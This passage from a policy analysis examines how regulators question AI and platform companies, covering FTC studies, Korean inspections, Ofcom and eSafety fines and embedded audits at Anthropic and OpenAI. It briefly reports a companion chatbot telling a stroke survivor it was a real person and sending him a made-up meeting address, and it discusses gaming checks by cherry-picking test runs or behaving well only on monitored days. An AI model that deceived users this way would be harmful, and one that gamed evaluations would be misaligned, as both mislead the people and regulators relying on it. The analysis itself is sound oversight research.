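The American study covered some of the same partnerships, but the FTC could compel the companies to hand over documents. On 25 January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. In each of the three partnerships between them, a cloud company had invested billions in a developer that needed its computers. The FTC limited itself to five requests so that it could finish quickly:

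- the agreements themselves, and the strategic reasons for them
- each company's influence over its partner, including regular meetings and board seats
- analyses of the deal's effects prepared for senior management
- senior management's documents since January 2022 on topics such as exclusivity, privileged access and competition in AI
- whatever the company had given to other governments on the same subjects

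A safety regulator could copy the last three. Managers commission internal analyses to make decisions, and many of the documents in this case dated from before the orders, so they are much better evidence than a reply written by a lawyer. A company can easily supply what it has told other governments, since the material already exists, and the regulator can then check whether the company told the EU something different.

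The companies sent information until September 2024. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) on 17 January 2025, just under a year after the orders. The documents added a good deal to what was already known.

| Topic | Already public | Added by the companies' documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic | Some of the companies saw a full takeover of the developer as a possibility |
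| Computing | Developers had promised to spend billions with their partners | Some discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones |
| Releases | Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | At least one developer could not release a new model itself before it was on its partner's cloud |
| Technology | Microsoft's chief executive said it could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared | At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output |
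| Business data | Little | One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends |

At least one company had said publicly that its investment was separate from the developer's commitment to buy cloud services, and that different teams had made the two decisions. Staff could compare this claim with internal documents, which suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Companies answering a questionnaire would presumably have repeated the public claim.

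Although the FTC was studying competition, some of what it found matters for security. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code. At least one let employees work inside the partner's teams, and one company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A regulator that asked a developer only about its own staff and buildings could miss that a second company has access to the developer's secrets. The FTC didn't examine how well the partners protected what they received, so its report doesn't show whether this access was dangerous.

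Readers of the FTC's report can't tell which developer most of the new findings concern. The FTC has to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so staff blacked out some passages and removed names from others. They often wrote "at least one partnership", which could mean one, two or all three of the partnerships studied. The developer that couldn't release a model ahead of its partner's cloud could be OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The FTC knows which developers are involved and can act on that information, but customers and other regulators can't get it from the report.

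The study also couldn't show whether the partners were getting special treatment or the usual price for a very large customer. Staff could see that the partners got larger discounts than the advertised ones, but they hadn't asked what other big customers paid in private deals.

All five commissioners voted to release the report, but two objected to its section on possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that the documents had added valuable insights, but argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry. He told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Staff had themselves written that a full analysis was beyond the report's scope. Ferguson is right about the industry as a whole, but the facts about the three partnerships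 are more reliable because the FTC had picked the largest such deals and had the contracts.

The study took less than a year but was still slightly out of date, because Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, after the companies had finished answering. Staff could add the investment from a press release, but not any undisclosed changes in the new agreement.

### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

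The FTC's next study dealt much more directly with safety practice. On 11 September 2025 it announced orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as friends or romantic partners: Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they measured, tested and monitored harm to children and teenagers before and after release, and what they did to reduce it. It also asked how they made money from users' attention, developed and approved characters, enforced their own age limits, and used personal information from conversations.

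According to *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025), the data the FTC requested included how much time each age group spent with the chatbots, which characters were most popular in each group, and how common sexually themed conversations with minors were. Holyoak had pressed for the study after reports that such conversations took place and that employees might have warned their companies about weak protection for young users.

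These figures will be hard to compare, because a company can count only the users it recognises as minors. Suppose that at each of two companies, 5 per cent of teenage users have sexual conversations with a chatbot. Half of the teenagers at each company gave a false adult age when they signed up, and 9 per cent of them have such conversations, compared with 1 per cent of those who gave their real age. The first company relies on the age that users state, so it reports 1 per cent. The second estimates age from behaviour and recognises all its teenagers, so it reports 5 per cent and looks five times worse because it checks age more carefully. To correct for this, the FTC would have to find out how each company determines age and how often the result is wrong.

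PPC Land reported that the companies had 45 days to reply, which put the deadline in late October 2025. The FTC has not yet published a report. In June 2026 Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating, that data was already arriving, and that he expected to publish "sometime next year", which would be 16 to 27 months after the orders. He said such studies usually take about five years, and that the FTC had picked the companies very selectively to avoid describing an industry that had since changed.

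Ferguson hoped that the findings would help Congress and state legislators, but by June at least seven states had already enacted restrictions on how chatbots deal with minors. Character.AI, one of the seven recipients, may not survive until the findings are published. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, written by Brinsa at the end of November 2026, said that the company was in bankruptcy proceedings and that a bidder had offered $10 million for a package including the app and its users' chat histories. Brinsa is a commentator, not a party to the case, but if the account is right, the FTC's findings about Character.AI could concern a product with a new owner.

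It is hard to say whether the orders made companies more careful. OpenAI and Meta announced new protections for teenagers in the same month, but *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that they did so before the FTC's announcement. OpenAI also had a strong reason to act anyway, because parents had recently sued it over the death of their son.

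One of OpenAI's measures also shows why the FTC should check the answers it gets. The company said parents who linked their account to their child's could receive a notification if the system detected acute distress. Brinsa describes a later test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, since any rate from about 7 to 93 per cent would fit the result. But an agency could run the same test with 400 accounts at every company that offers such a feature, without needing access to company premises. Nothing public indicates that the FTC has done this.

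The choice of questions has also drawn criticism. Two US senators, Scott and Gillibrand (2026), asked the FTC to examine harm to older users as well. They described the kind of case that questions about minors won't uncover, in which an AI companion repeatedly assured a man with reduced concentration after a stroke that it was a real person and sent him a made-up address where they could meet.

In June, Ferguson explained why the study should come before any lawsuits: "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." After the summer's security incidents, the FTC opened an enforcement investigation, separate from the chatbot study. It confirmed in September that it was looking into several AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). In October it subpoenaed two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson confirmed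 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

These subpoenas deal directly with safety practices. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. With these documents, the FTC can compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with what its staff wrote about them internally. This is useful to a consumer protection agency, which can punish companies for misleading their customers. The FTC also planned to make executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

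Anthropic was not included in the chatbot study, so when the FTC asked about the company's safeguards, it had no earlier answers to compare with the new ones. The FTC, like the European Commission, will also have to put the same questions to other developers before it can compare the two companies with them.

### South Korea's inspections

South Korea's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, began inspecting services based on large language models in November 2023, together with the Korea Internet & Security Agency. In February 2024 inspectors were visiting about ten Korean and foreign companies, including Google and the Korean internet companies Naver and Kakao, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Conducts Personal Data Self-Determination Rights Audit for AI Developers*.

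On 27 March 2024, less than five months after starting its review, the Commission recommended improvements to six companies. MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and the Korean start-up Wrtn. Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission Recommends Improvements to 6 AI Companies* reported that they generally met the basic requirements of Korean privacy law but had some deficiencies. Developers hadn't done enough to remove identity numbers and similar details from the web pages they used for training. Companies also had people read some users' conversations to improve the models, without telling users clearly enough. The Commission recommended that they filter the training data better, tell users about the human readers, and make conversations easier to delete.

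The results are limited as evidence. About ten companies received visits and six received recommendations, which are weaker than orders. It isn't clear whether the other companies were sound or fell outside the final scope. The six are named, but press accounts mostly describe faults in the group as a whole, so readers can't tell which company had which problem or how serious it was.

The Commission had promised to keep monitoring the technology, as Chambers notes, and it went on to review other companies. In June 2024 it recommended changes at four providers of AI applications: SK Telecom, Naver's subsidiary Snow, the translation company DeepL and the medical company VUNO (Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators*). SK Telecom's assistant, which summarises phone calls, stored the text on a system that kept no access logs, so the company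 couldn't have known whether an employee had been reading customers' calls.

Two years after its first recommendations, the Commission was still dealing with similar problems. In March 2026 it reviewed the privacy policies of generative AI services and found them lacking, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking*. Some companies were slow to handle complaints, and some apps made users log in before they could read the policy. The Commission called in eleven companies, including all six from 2024, to discuss issues such as how to explain that people's prompts are used in training. The six may not have fully acted on the earlier recommendations, or the Commission may have raised its expectations. The Commission could tell which only if it had measured the same things both times.

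When the same regulator investigated DeepSeek alone, it found that the Chinese developer's app was silently contacting servers belonging to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek withdrew the app from Korean app stores in February 2025. In April the Commission ordered it to stop the unlawful transfers, delete the data it had already exported, publish a policy in Korean and undergo follow-up audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission could detect the transfers without relying on DeepSeek's word, because anyone with the right tools can observe the traffic an app sends. It could therefore run the same check on every popular chatbot in Korea at modest cost. A regulator can't observe the security of model weights from outside, however.

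### Speed, names and checks

The voluntary British review and the Korean inspections took about the same time, and both were much faster than the FTC's compulsory studies, even though compulsory powers might be expected to speed up a review and inspections to slow it down. The volume of material is a likely reason. The CMA asked short questions and wrote about the market in general, whereas FTC staff had to read internal documents and then clear what they could publish. The Korean inspectors had a narrow topic and an existing law that set out what to look for. With only four reviews, other explanations are possible, including how many staff each regulator assigned.

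A year's delay is a serious drawback for reviews of frontier developers, because their models change within months. Company practices probably change more slowly, so findings about staffing or reporting lines may stay useful longer than those about test results. A regulator could also publish in stages, as the CMA did, and release simple counts while it is still reading the documents.

So far, the reviews have seldom both named companies and published details about each one. The Korean authority named six companies but described their faults mostly as a group. The FTC described contracts and internal strategy in detail but did not disclose which partnership it was describing. Someone choosing between two developers would need to know which one had a fault and how serious it was, and none of the reviews provides that information for a safety practice.

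The table counts months from the launch or the orders, up to early December 2026 for the unfinished study.

| Review | Recipients | Power | Months to publication | Firms named? | Answers checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA, foundation models | Developers, suppliers, customers, investors, academics | Voluntary | 4.5 for the first report, 11 for the update | In the map of partnerships, but not with their answers | Against research and other parties' accounts, without inspections |
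| FTC, AI partnerships | 5 companies | Compulsory | 12 | As recipients, but seldom in the new findings | Partly, against internal documents that the companies supplied |
| FTC, companion chatbots | 7 companies | Compulsory | No report after nearly 15 | As recipients | Not known |
| South Korea, language model services | About 10 inspected, 6 given recommendations | On-site inspection, followed by recommendations | Under 5 | The 6 that received recommendations | Yes, by inspectors |

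## How firms can shape their answers, and what regulators do about it

The published results of these reviews don't show whether any AI developer answered a question wrongly, but there are known cases of online platforms giving bad answers. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, fined the companies behind TikTok and OnlyFans for inaccurate answers to compulsory requests, and an Australian court penalised X for an incomplete reply. In each case the regulator was questioning several platforms, so the cases also offer some evidence on whether comparing firms helps to expose bad answers.

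### Five explanations for one wrong answer

Suppose a regulator asks five AI developers how long their staff take to review an alert about suspected misuse. All five answer "24 hours", but the true average at each is five days, and each could be wrong for a different reason.

| Explanation | What happened at the company | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A dashboard counted alerts that software had closed as alerts that a person had reviewed | The company used the same wrong figure in its own planning |
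| Narrow reading | The lawyer took "alert" to mean only the most serious category, which staff do review within a day | Drafts of the reply, and the definition of an alert that staff normally use |
| Selective disclosure | The company gave the figure for its chatbot and left out its service for businesses, where the delays occur | Internal reports that cover both products |
| Policy written for the question | Managers adopted a 24-hour rule a week before the deadline and hired nobody to carry it out | The date of the rule, and review times before and after it |
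| Falsehood | A manager saw the five-day figure and told the lawyer to write "24 hours" | A message or a witness showing that the manager knew |

The regulator could tell from the alert logs that something was wrong at all five companies, but not why. To find out why, it would need to know how each company prepared its reply. The AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a developer has a reason to call a false answer an innocent mistake. Some false answers also fall between an error and a lie, as when a manager suspects that the dashboard is unreliable and decides not to ask.

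If most of the errors in companies' answers flatter them, that does not prove that the companies lied. Honest mistakes should be about as likely to make a company look worse as better, but people tend to recheck figures that embarrass them. Suppose that companies make 100 honest errors, 50 flattering and 50 unflattering, and that before replying they catch 20 per cent of the flattering ones and 60 per cent of the unflattering ones. Of the 60 errors that remain, 40 are flattering.

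### TikTok and OnlyFans

TikTok's error made the company look worse. In 2023, for a report on how video platforms protect children, Ofcom required TikTok to say how many users had turned on Family Pairing, which lets parents link their account to a teenager's and control settings such as screen time. According to Ofcom's *Final Decision On the breach and penalty in respect of TikTok’s compliance* (2024), TikTok had two weeks to comment on a draft of the request, then eight weeks and a short extension to answer. It replied on 4 September with daily figures for April to June.

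On 31 October Ofcom asked TikTok to confirm the figures Ofcom planned to publish. Ten days later, a team at TikTok noticed anomalies in the system that tracked Family Pairing. It isn't clear whether Ofcom's letter prompted the team to look. On 13 November TikTok asked Ofcom to keep the data confidential, without mentioning that it might be wrong, and the team that had found the problem didn't notify a second team until the 18th. TikTok told Ofcom about the problem on 1 December. Ofcom had to remove the data from its report, which came out two weeks later.

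TikTok did not produce new figures until the end of March 2024. These were higher than the old ones and showed that between 4 and 5 per cent of its British teenage users had Family Pairing turned on that February, according to Ofcom's *How video-sharing platforms protect children from encountering harmful videos*. Ofcom found no sign that TikTok had misled it deliberately or recklessly, but criticised the company for not checking the data against another available source. It set a fine of £2.5 million, about 0.56 per cent of TikTok's stated revenue, then reduced it by a quarter because the company admitted liability.

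Fenix, which runs OnlyFans, mistakenly told Ofcom that its age check was stricter than it was. To open an account, a new user uploads a live picture and software estimates their age. Anyone who appears older than a "challenge age" can go ahead, and anyone else has to prove in another way that they are over 18. Ofcom's *Final Decision CW/01283/04/24* (2025) recounts that Fenix gave the challenge age as 23 in September 2022 and again in August 2023, when it described its approach as cautious. The software was actually using 20 both times, because a programmer had entered the wrong number in November 2021.

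A three-year difference in the challenge age can greatly change how many children get through. If the software's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, an invented figure, a challenge age of 23 would let through 0.8 per cent of 17-year-olds, and one of 20 would let through 11.5 per cent, or 14 times as many. Ofcom also looked into whether the age checks had worked well enough to protect children, but it closed that part of the investigation without a finding (Ofcom, *Investigating OnlyFans' compliance with its duties to protect under-18s from restricted material*, 2024).

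Fenix discovered the mistake in January 2024, when a slide in a presentation by the software's supplier showed the number 20. It told Ofcom 18 days after the supplier confirmed the figure. By then the wrong number had been in a published Ofcom report for 15 months, and Ofcom (2025) complained about the extra work of issuing a correction. Ofcom fined Fenix £1.05 million, after a 30 per cent reduction for settling. That was roughly 0.1 per cent of Fenix's worldwide revenue in 2023.

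There is no indication in either decision that other platforms' answers helped to expose the errors. Comparing answers can draw attention to a strange one, but both of these wrong answers were plausible. A challenge age of 23 is a sensible figure, and it is easy to believe that few parents use parental controls.

### X and the Australian notices

In February 2023 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, sent compulsory notices to Google, Twitter (now X), TikTok, Twitch and Discord, asking how they detected and prevented the sexual exploitation of children. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023) explains that each company got its own set of questions and that eSafety did not verify the answers. Where companies had reported on similar issues, eSafety presented their answers side by side. The table gives three examples from eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short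 in tackling child sexual exploitation*.

| Company | Median time to respond to users' reports | Detects abuse in livestreams? | Languages that moderators cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 5 minutes, for public content | Yes | 73 |
| Twitch | 8 minutes | Yes | 24 |
| Discord | 13 hours, for direct messages | No | 29 |
| Google | Not provided | Yes, on YouTube | At least 71 |
| Twitter | Not provided | Not provided | 12 |

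The comparison cast doubt on Discord's claim that detecting abuse in livestreams was "prohibitively expensive", because three other companies said they were doing it. It also made Twitter's failure to give a response time harder to excuse, since three companies had given theirs. However, it couldn't show whether Twitter had measures for livestreams that it had failed to describe. After the report came out, X (formerly Twitter) told eSafety that its answer on livestreams had been inaccurate because of "an inadvertent error", and sent a new one.

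eSafety gave Google a formal warning, partly because Google had combined figures for several services when eSafety wanted them separately. A combined figure can hide poor performance on one of the services. If a company handles 900 reports on one service in an hour each and 100 reports on another in 50 hours each, the overall average is less than six hours.

eSafety considered Twitter's failures more serious. It issued a fine of A$610,500 in October 2023 and later went to court, where eSafety alleged that X had failed to answer some questions at all and others truthfully and accurately. X argued that it didn't have to comply with a notice sent to Twitter, Inc., which had merged into it two weeks before the deadline. It lost that argument in October 2024 and again on appeal in July 2025, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*.

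The case, *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), ended in the Federal Court of Australia in May 2026 with an agreed penalty of A$650,000. X admitted that it left all or part of three of the 31 questions blank and answered eleven others incompletely. It did not admit to giving an untruthful answer, and the court did not find that it gave one. The case therefore doesn't settle whether X was careless or selective. Outsiders can't check X's replies because the court kept them confidential so that offenders couldn't use them to evade detection.

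Companies can argue that regulators cause many bad answers by asking vague questions. An engineer and a lawyer may read "detect" differently, and a company may not store its data in the form a question assumes. The Australian judge accepted that X needed significant time and resources to reply, partly because of how it stored its data, and that this was the first such notice Twitter had received. The law requires companies to answer only "to the extent" that they can, and the judge recognised that X could have argued at length about what that meant.

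This argument explains narrow readings and generic answers better than it explains the British cases. Ofcom asked how many people used a feature and how an age check worked, and both companies gave specific numbers that were wrong. In Australia, eSafety had invited the companies to discuss anything unclear, but neither Google nor Twitter asked for clarification before the deadline.

Regulators can still reduce the problem by letting companies comment on draft questions, as Ofcom did, but this also gives companies extra time to write a policy and a chance to lobby for looser definitions. When one company asks for clarification, the regulator could send its answer to all the others. It could also ask each company to state how it interpreted the question. A company that counted only its most serious alerts would then have to say so, or make a false statement that the regulator could penalise.

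### Good behaviour on the days that count

A company can also give a true answer about a period in which it behaved unusually well. Air pollution in the United States provides good evidence of this. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency lets many monitoring stations measure airborne particles on only one day in six, and it publishes the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite observations from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these stations on monitored and unmonitored days. Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so a regular difference between those days probably comes from the monitoring schedule.

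The satellite detected 1.6 per cent less particulate pollution on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap disappeared when a station closed, and Zou found none around stations that took measurements every day. It grew to more than 7 per cent when a county's recent readings approached the legal limit, and was almost zero in the same county after a spell of clean air. On monitored days, cities were also 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning asking people to pollute less, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. They had a reason to, because the agency penalises whole counties for exceeding the limit.

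A small difference can be enough to escape a penalty. For most of that period, one of the limits was an average of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. Suppose that a county averages 15.5 on unmonitored days and 7 per cent less, or 14.4, on monitored ones. Its official average is under the limit, but its true average is

(5 × 15.5 + 14.4) / 6 ≈ 15.3.

An AI developer that knew a regulator would ask about June could do much the same, moving engineers to alert review for the month and then back to product work. Asking about six months makes this more expensive, but if every annual request covers January to June, the regulator never sees July to December. It could ask for the whole year instead. Daily air monitoring costs about twice as much per station as monitoring one day in six ($41,000 a year against $21,000, on the agency's 1993 figures), because staff have to collect and analyse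 filters. A developer's software, by contrast, can usually log every day's alerts for little more than the cost of logging one day's.

Continuous records help only if they are complete. *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) examines the strategic shutdown of pollution monitors, a form of selective disclosure. Regulators should therefore ask AI developers how many hours their monitoring was off, and why.

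### When companies learn the questions

Companies also learn from each request what regulators are likely to reward in the next one. Over several rounds, their practices can converge as each company adopts whatever earned credit last time. This may have happened with written policies between the SEC's two cybersecurity sweeps.

Many regulators would consider it a success if companies studied their questions and converged on the practices those questions describe. One of eSafety's stated purposes in sending notices is to "incentivise improvements in safety standards". On this view, if a platform starts scanning uploads for known abuse images because a regulator asked whether it does, its motive hardly matters.

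This is convincing when the practice is itself the protection, but less so when it is only a sign of good protection, because the sign is easier to produce. Suppose a developer moves three of its ten investigators to the first review of alerts. The average wait falls from 30 hours to 12, but the remaining seven investigators are overloaded and now identify 60 per cent of the real abusers instead of 80. A regulator that asks only about speed would see an improvement. It could ask for both figures, but the developer might then neglect something else.

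Regulators can test how much of an improvement is real by leaving some questions out of the first request. Suppose a regulator asks twelve developers about one practice but not about a closely related one. Afterwards, the number with the first practice rises from five to eleven, while the number with the second rises only from five to six. The developers have probably prepared for the questions they expected. The regulator would need old records to establish the earlier figure for the second practice, and it can withhold each question only once, because asking it reveals it.

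Even sincere convergence can leave developers with the same weaknesses. If all twelve developers adopt the same monitoring method because the form favours it, a criminal who learns to avoid detection at one company can avoid it at the rest.

A company can also change its practice to match its answer. When Fenix found that its challenge age was set to 20, it raised the setting to 23, the figure it had reported to Ofcom. Three days later it lowered it to 21.

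### Signatures and fines

One remedy is to require a senior executive to certify each reply. This gives a named person something to lose if the reply is false and makes it harder for managers to blame whoever drafted it. Certification is less effective at preventing honest errors. At Fenix, the executive responsible for the answer had relied on the team's confirmations and could have signed in good faith. A certificate would have been more useful if it had required someone to open the settings and record the number, the date and their own name. Certification also doesn't prevent a company from reading the question narrowly, since the executive can truthfully certify an answer to the question as the company understood it.

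Fines give companies a reason to check their answers, but they can also discourage a company from admitting a mistake it has just found. Ofcom gave significant weight to the fact that TikTok had reported its own error, and still fined it £1.875 million. The legal maximum was 5 per cent of qualifying revenue, or about £22.3 million on TikTok's figures. Suppose that Ofcom would impose the maximum on a company that hid an error. A company that cared only about money would confess if the chance of discovery were higher than

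1.875 / 22.3 ≈ 8.4 per cent.

If the fine for a prompt confession were £0.5 million, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent. A lower fine for confessing also gives companies less reason to check their answers before they reply, so a regulator might reserve the lower fine for those that come forward within a few days. TikTok took 22 days by Ofcom's count, and Ofcom treated Fenix's 18-day delay as an aggravating factor.

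In the Australian case, the penalty was far smaller than the one the government had threatened. When eSafety sent its notices, the Australian Government warned of fines of up to A$687,500 a day for non-compliance. X's breach lasted 37 days, so the fine could have reached about A$25 million. In court, eSafety and X agreed that the maximum for the whole breach was A$687,500. The judge thought that a penalty close to the maximum would be a deterrent and more than "a cost of doing business". That seems optimistic for a company of X's size, especially as it paid three years after the breach. eSafety's *Summary of response to non-periodic notice issued to X Corp. (Twitter)* (2024) records that X also failed to comply with a second notice, on online hate, but this isn't good evidence that fines fail to deter, because X received that notice before the October 2023 fine.

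### Questions that check one another

Regulators can write questions so that a wrong answer conflicts with another answer. Suppose a developer says that its staff review all 10,000 alerts a week, each review takes 15 minutes, and five people do the work. The reviews would take 2,500 hours a week, but five people working full time have only about 200. At least one of the answers must be wrong, and the regulator can tell without visiting the company.

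Cross-checking answers works only if they come from different sources. Ofcom asked Fenix about its age checks in two successive years and got the same wrong number, because both answers relied on the same mistaken belief. The supplier had the correct setting, so Ofcom could have found the discrepancy in 2022 if it had also asked the supplier. AI developers' outside evaluators, cloud providers and large customers also hold their own records of the events that developers report on. A developer that wanted to deceive the regulator would have to persuade them to join in, or hope that the regulator did not ask them.

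Comparing developers is better at exposing missing answers. If eleven companies can say how many alerts they reviewed, the twelfth will find it hard to argue that the figure can't be produced. A regulator can also compare services within one company. eSafety found that Google offered other companies its own tool for recognising known abuse videos but did not use it on Gmail or its messaging services. Google couldn't easily say that the technology was unavailable to it, although it might have had other reasons for not using the tool, such as the tool not suiting those services.

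### Reports from staff and unannounced checks

Employees can report a false answer only if they know the truth and have seen the answer. At Fenix, apparently nobody noticed for 26 months that the setting was wrong, so a whistleblower channel alone would not have helped. At TikTok, some staff knew about the anomalies three weeks before Ofcom did. Whistleblower channels are most useful against falsehoods, selective disclosure and policies that exist only on paper, because the people who do the work usually know that the official account leaves something out.

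Engineers rarely see what their company's lawyers tell a regulator. An AI regulator could require each developer to show the relevant part of its reply to the staff whose work it describes, and to tell them how to contact the regulator confidentially. This would also catch some honest errors before the reply is sent. In small teams a manager might guess who had complained, so the regulator would need to hide the source, perhaps by asking all developers the same follow-up question. It would also have to act on what it heard, which the SEC's Boston office failed to do in 2003.

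Unannounced checks remove the advantage that Zou found in a published schedule. Suppose that a developer neglects its alerts on one day in five. If the regulator checks n days at random, the chance that it picks at least one bad day is

1 − 0.8^n,

or 67 per cent for five days and 89 per cent for ten. If the developer chooses the days, the chance is close to zero. The regulator doesn't necessarily have to visit. It can name ten dates in the past and ask for those days' logs within 48 hours, when it is too late to assign more staff. The developer could still alter the logs, but that would be a deliberate falsification and more people would probably have to know about it.

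Pressure for checks of this kind is growing in Europe. In their open letter of November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the AI Act's hardest duties rest on self-declaration. Uuk reports that they also urged the EU to follow up the Commission's information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter's supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

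Evaluation results are a good place to start checking what developers declare, because the regulator can repeat a test. Suppose a model meets a safety target in only 30 per cent of test runs. A developer that runs the test five times and reports the best result has an 83 per cent chance of reporting a pass (1 − 0.7^5), and its report would describe a run that really took place. A regulator that repeated the test once would see a failure 70 per cent of the time. It could also require developers to list every run, including failures. The Commission would have to choose its tests carefully, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers were about to begin, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

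## What audits inside a single AI company reveal

A regulator that repeats a developer's test learns whether one reported result can be reproduced. An auditor inside the company can also see results that the company never reported, talk to the people who produced them, and return with more questions. The fullest public example of such an audit is from 2026, when METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If a company's models do much of the work of building new ones, the company may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone has planned for. Outsiders can hardly see this happening, because a company can use its strongest models internally long before it releases them.

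### The terms of access

In October 2026 six METR staff began working inside Anthropic with what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they have company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools and systems about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic likens them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

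Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators such as METR see the material and publish their conclusions. The public still can't check the material, but it can trust METR's conclusions instead of the company's.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that predated the October announcement and had much weaker terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. But even an unused veto makes the published record harder to interpret, because a blocked review may leave no trace. Suppose METR writes ten reviews, five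 of them critical, and a company blocks three of the critical ones. Readers then see seven reviews, of which two, or 29 per cent, are critical, when the true share is half.

OpenAI made its own arrangements in mid-November, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; and Transluce and Goodfire, which build tools for studying how models work. According to OpenAI, outsiders had tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, and their tests of GPT-5 covered risks such as deception and offensive hacking. Those tests concerned the models, whereas an embedded assessor can also study how the company runs its safety work, if the assessor's agreed scope allows it.

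| Arrangement | Can the company stop publication? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risks at Anthropic, October 2026 | Yes | Anything, though it removed nothing |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR mentions no veto | Any non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, since October 2026 | No | Narrow categories of information |
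| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, since November 2026 | No, but it can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

A report delayed by three months could easily describe a model that most customers had stopped using, since Anthropic released three of its strongest models between June and September 2026. "Confidential information" is also a broad category, since nearly everything an embedded assessor sees is confidential. The OpenAI agreements are only weeks old, and most of the evidence on what deep access reveals comes from Anthropic.

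### Eleven weeks on research speed

METR did most of its assessment of research speed before the October access began. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the company's internal use of AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list of evidence, which also includes internal metrics on both main stages of training and forecasts of a future model's performance.

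The main measurement used Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "around twice" but, as Bot Mutiny reports, wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

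Access to unreleased models mattered because their scores rule out an argument that the public models leave open. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise kept to its old pace. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for a small Claude model, was about 1.7.

A steeper curve doesn't show why Anthropic's progress sped up. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, the simplest reading is that AI is responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and that without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR thinks other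 factors mattered more in late 2025.

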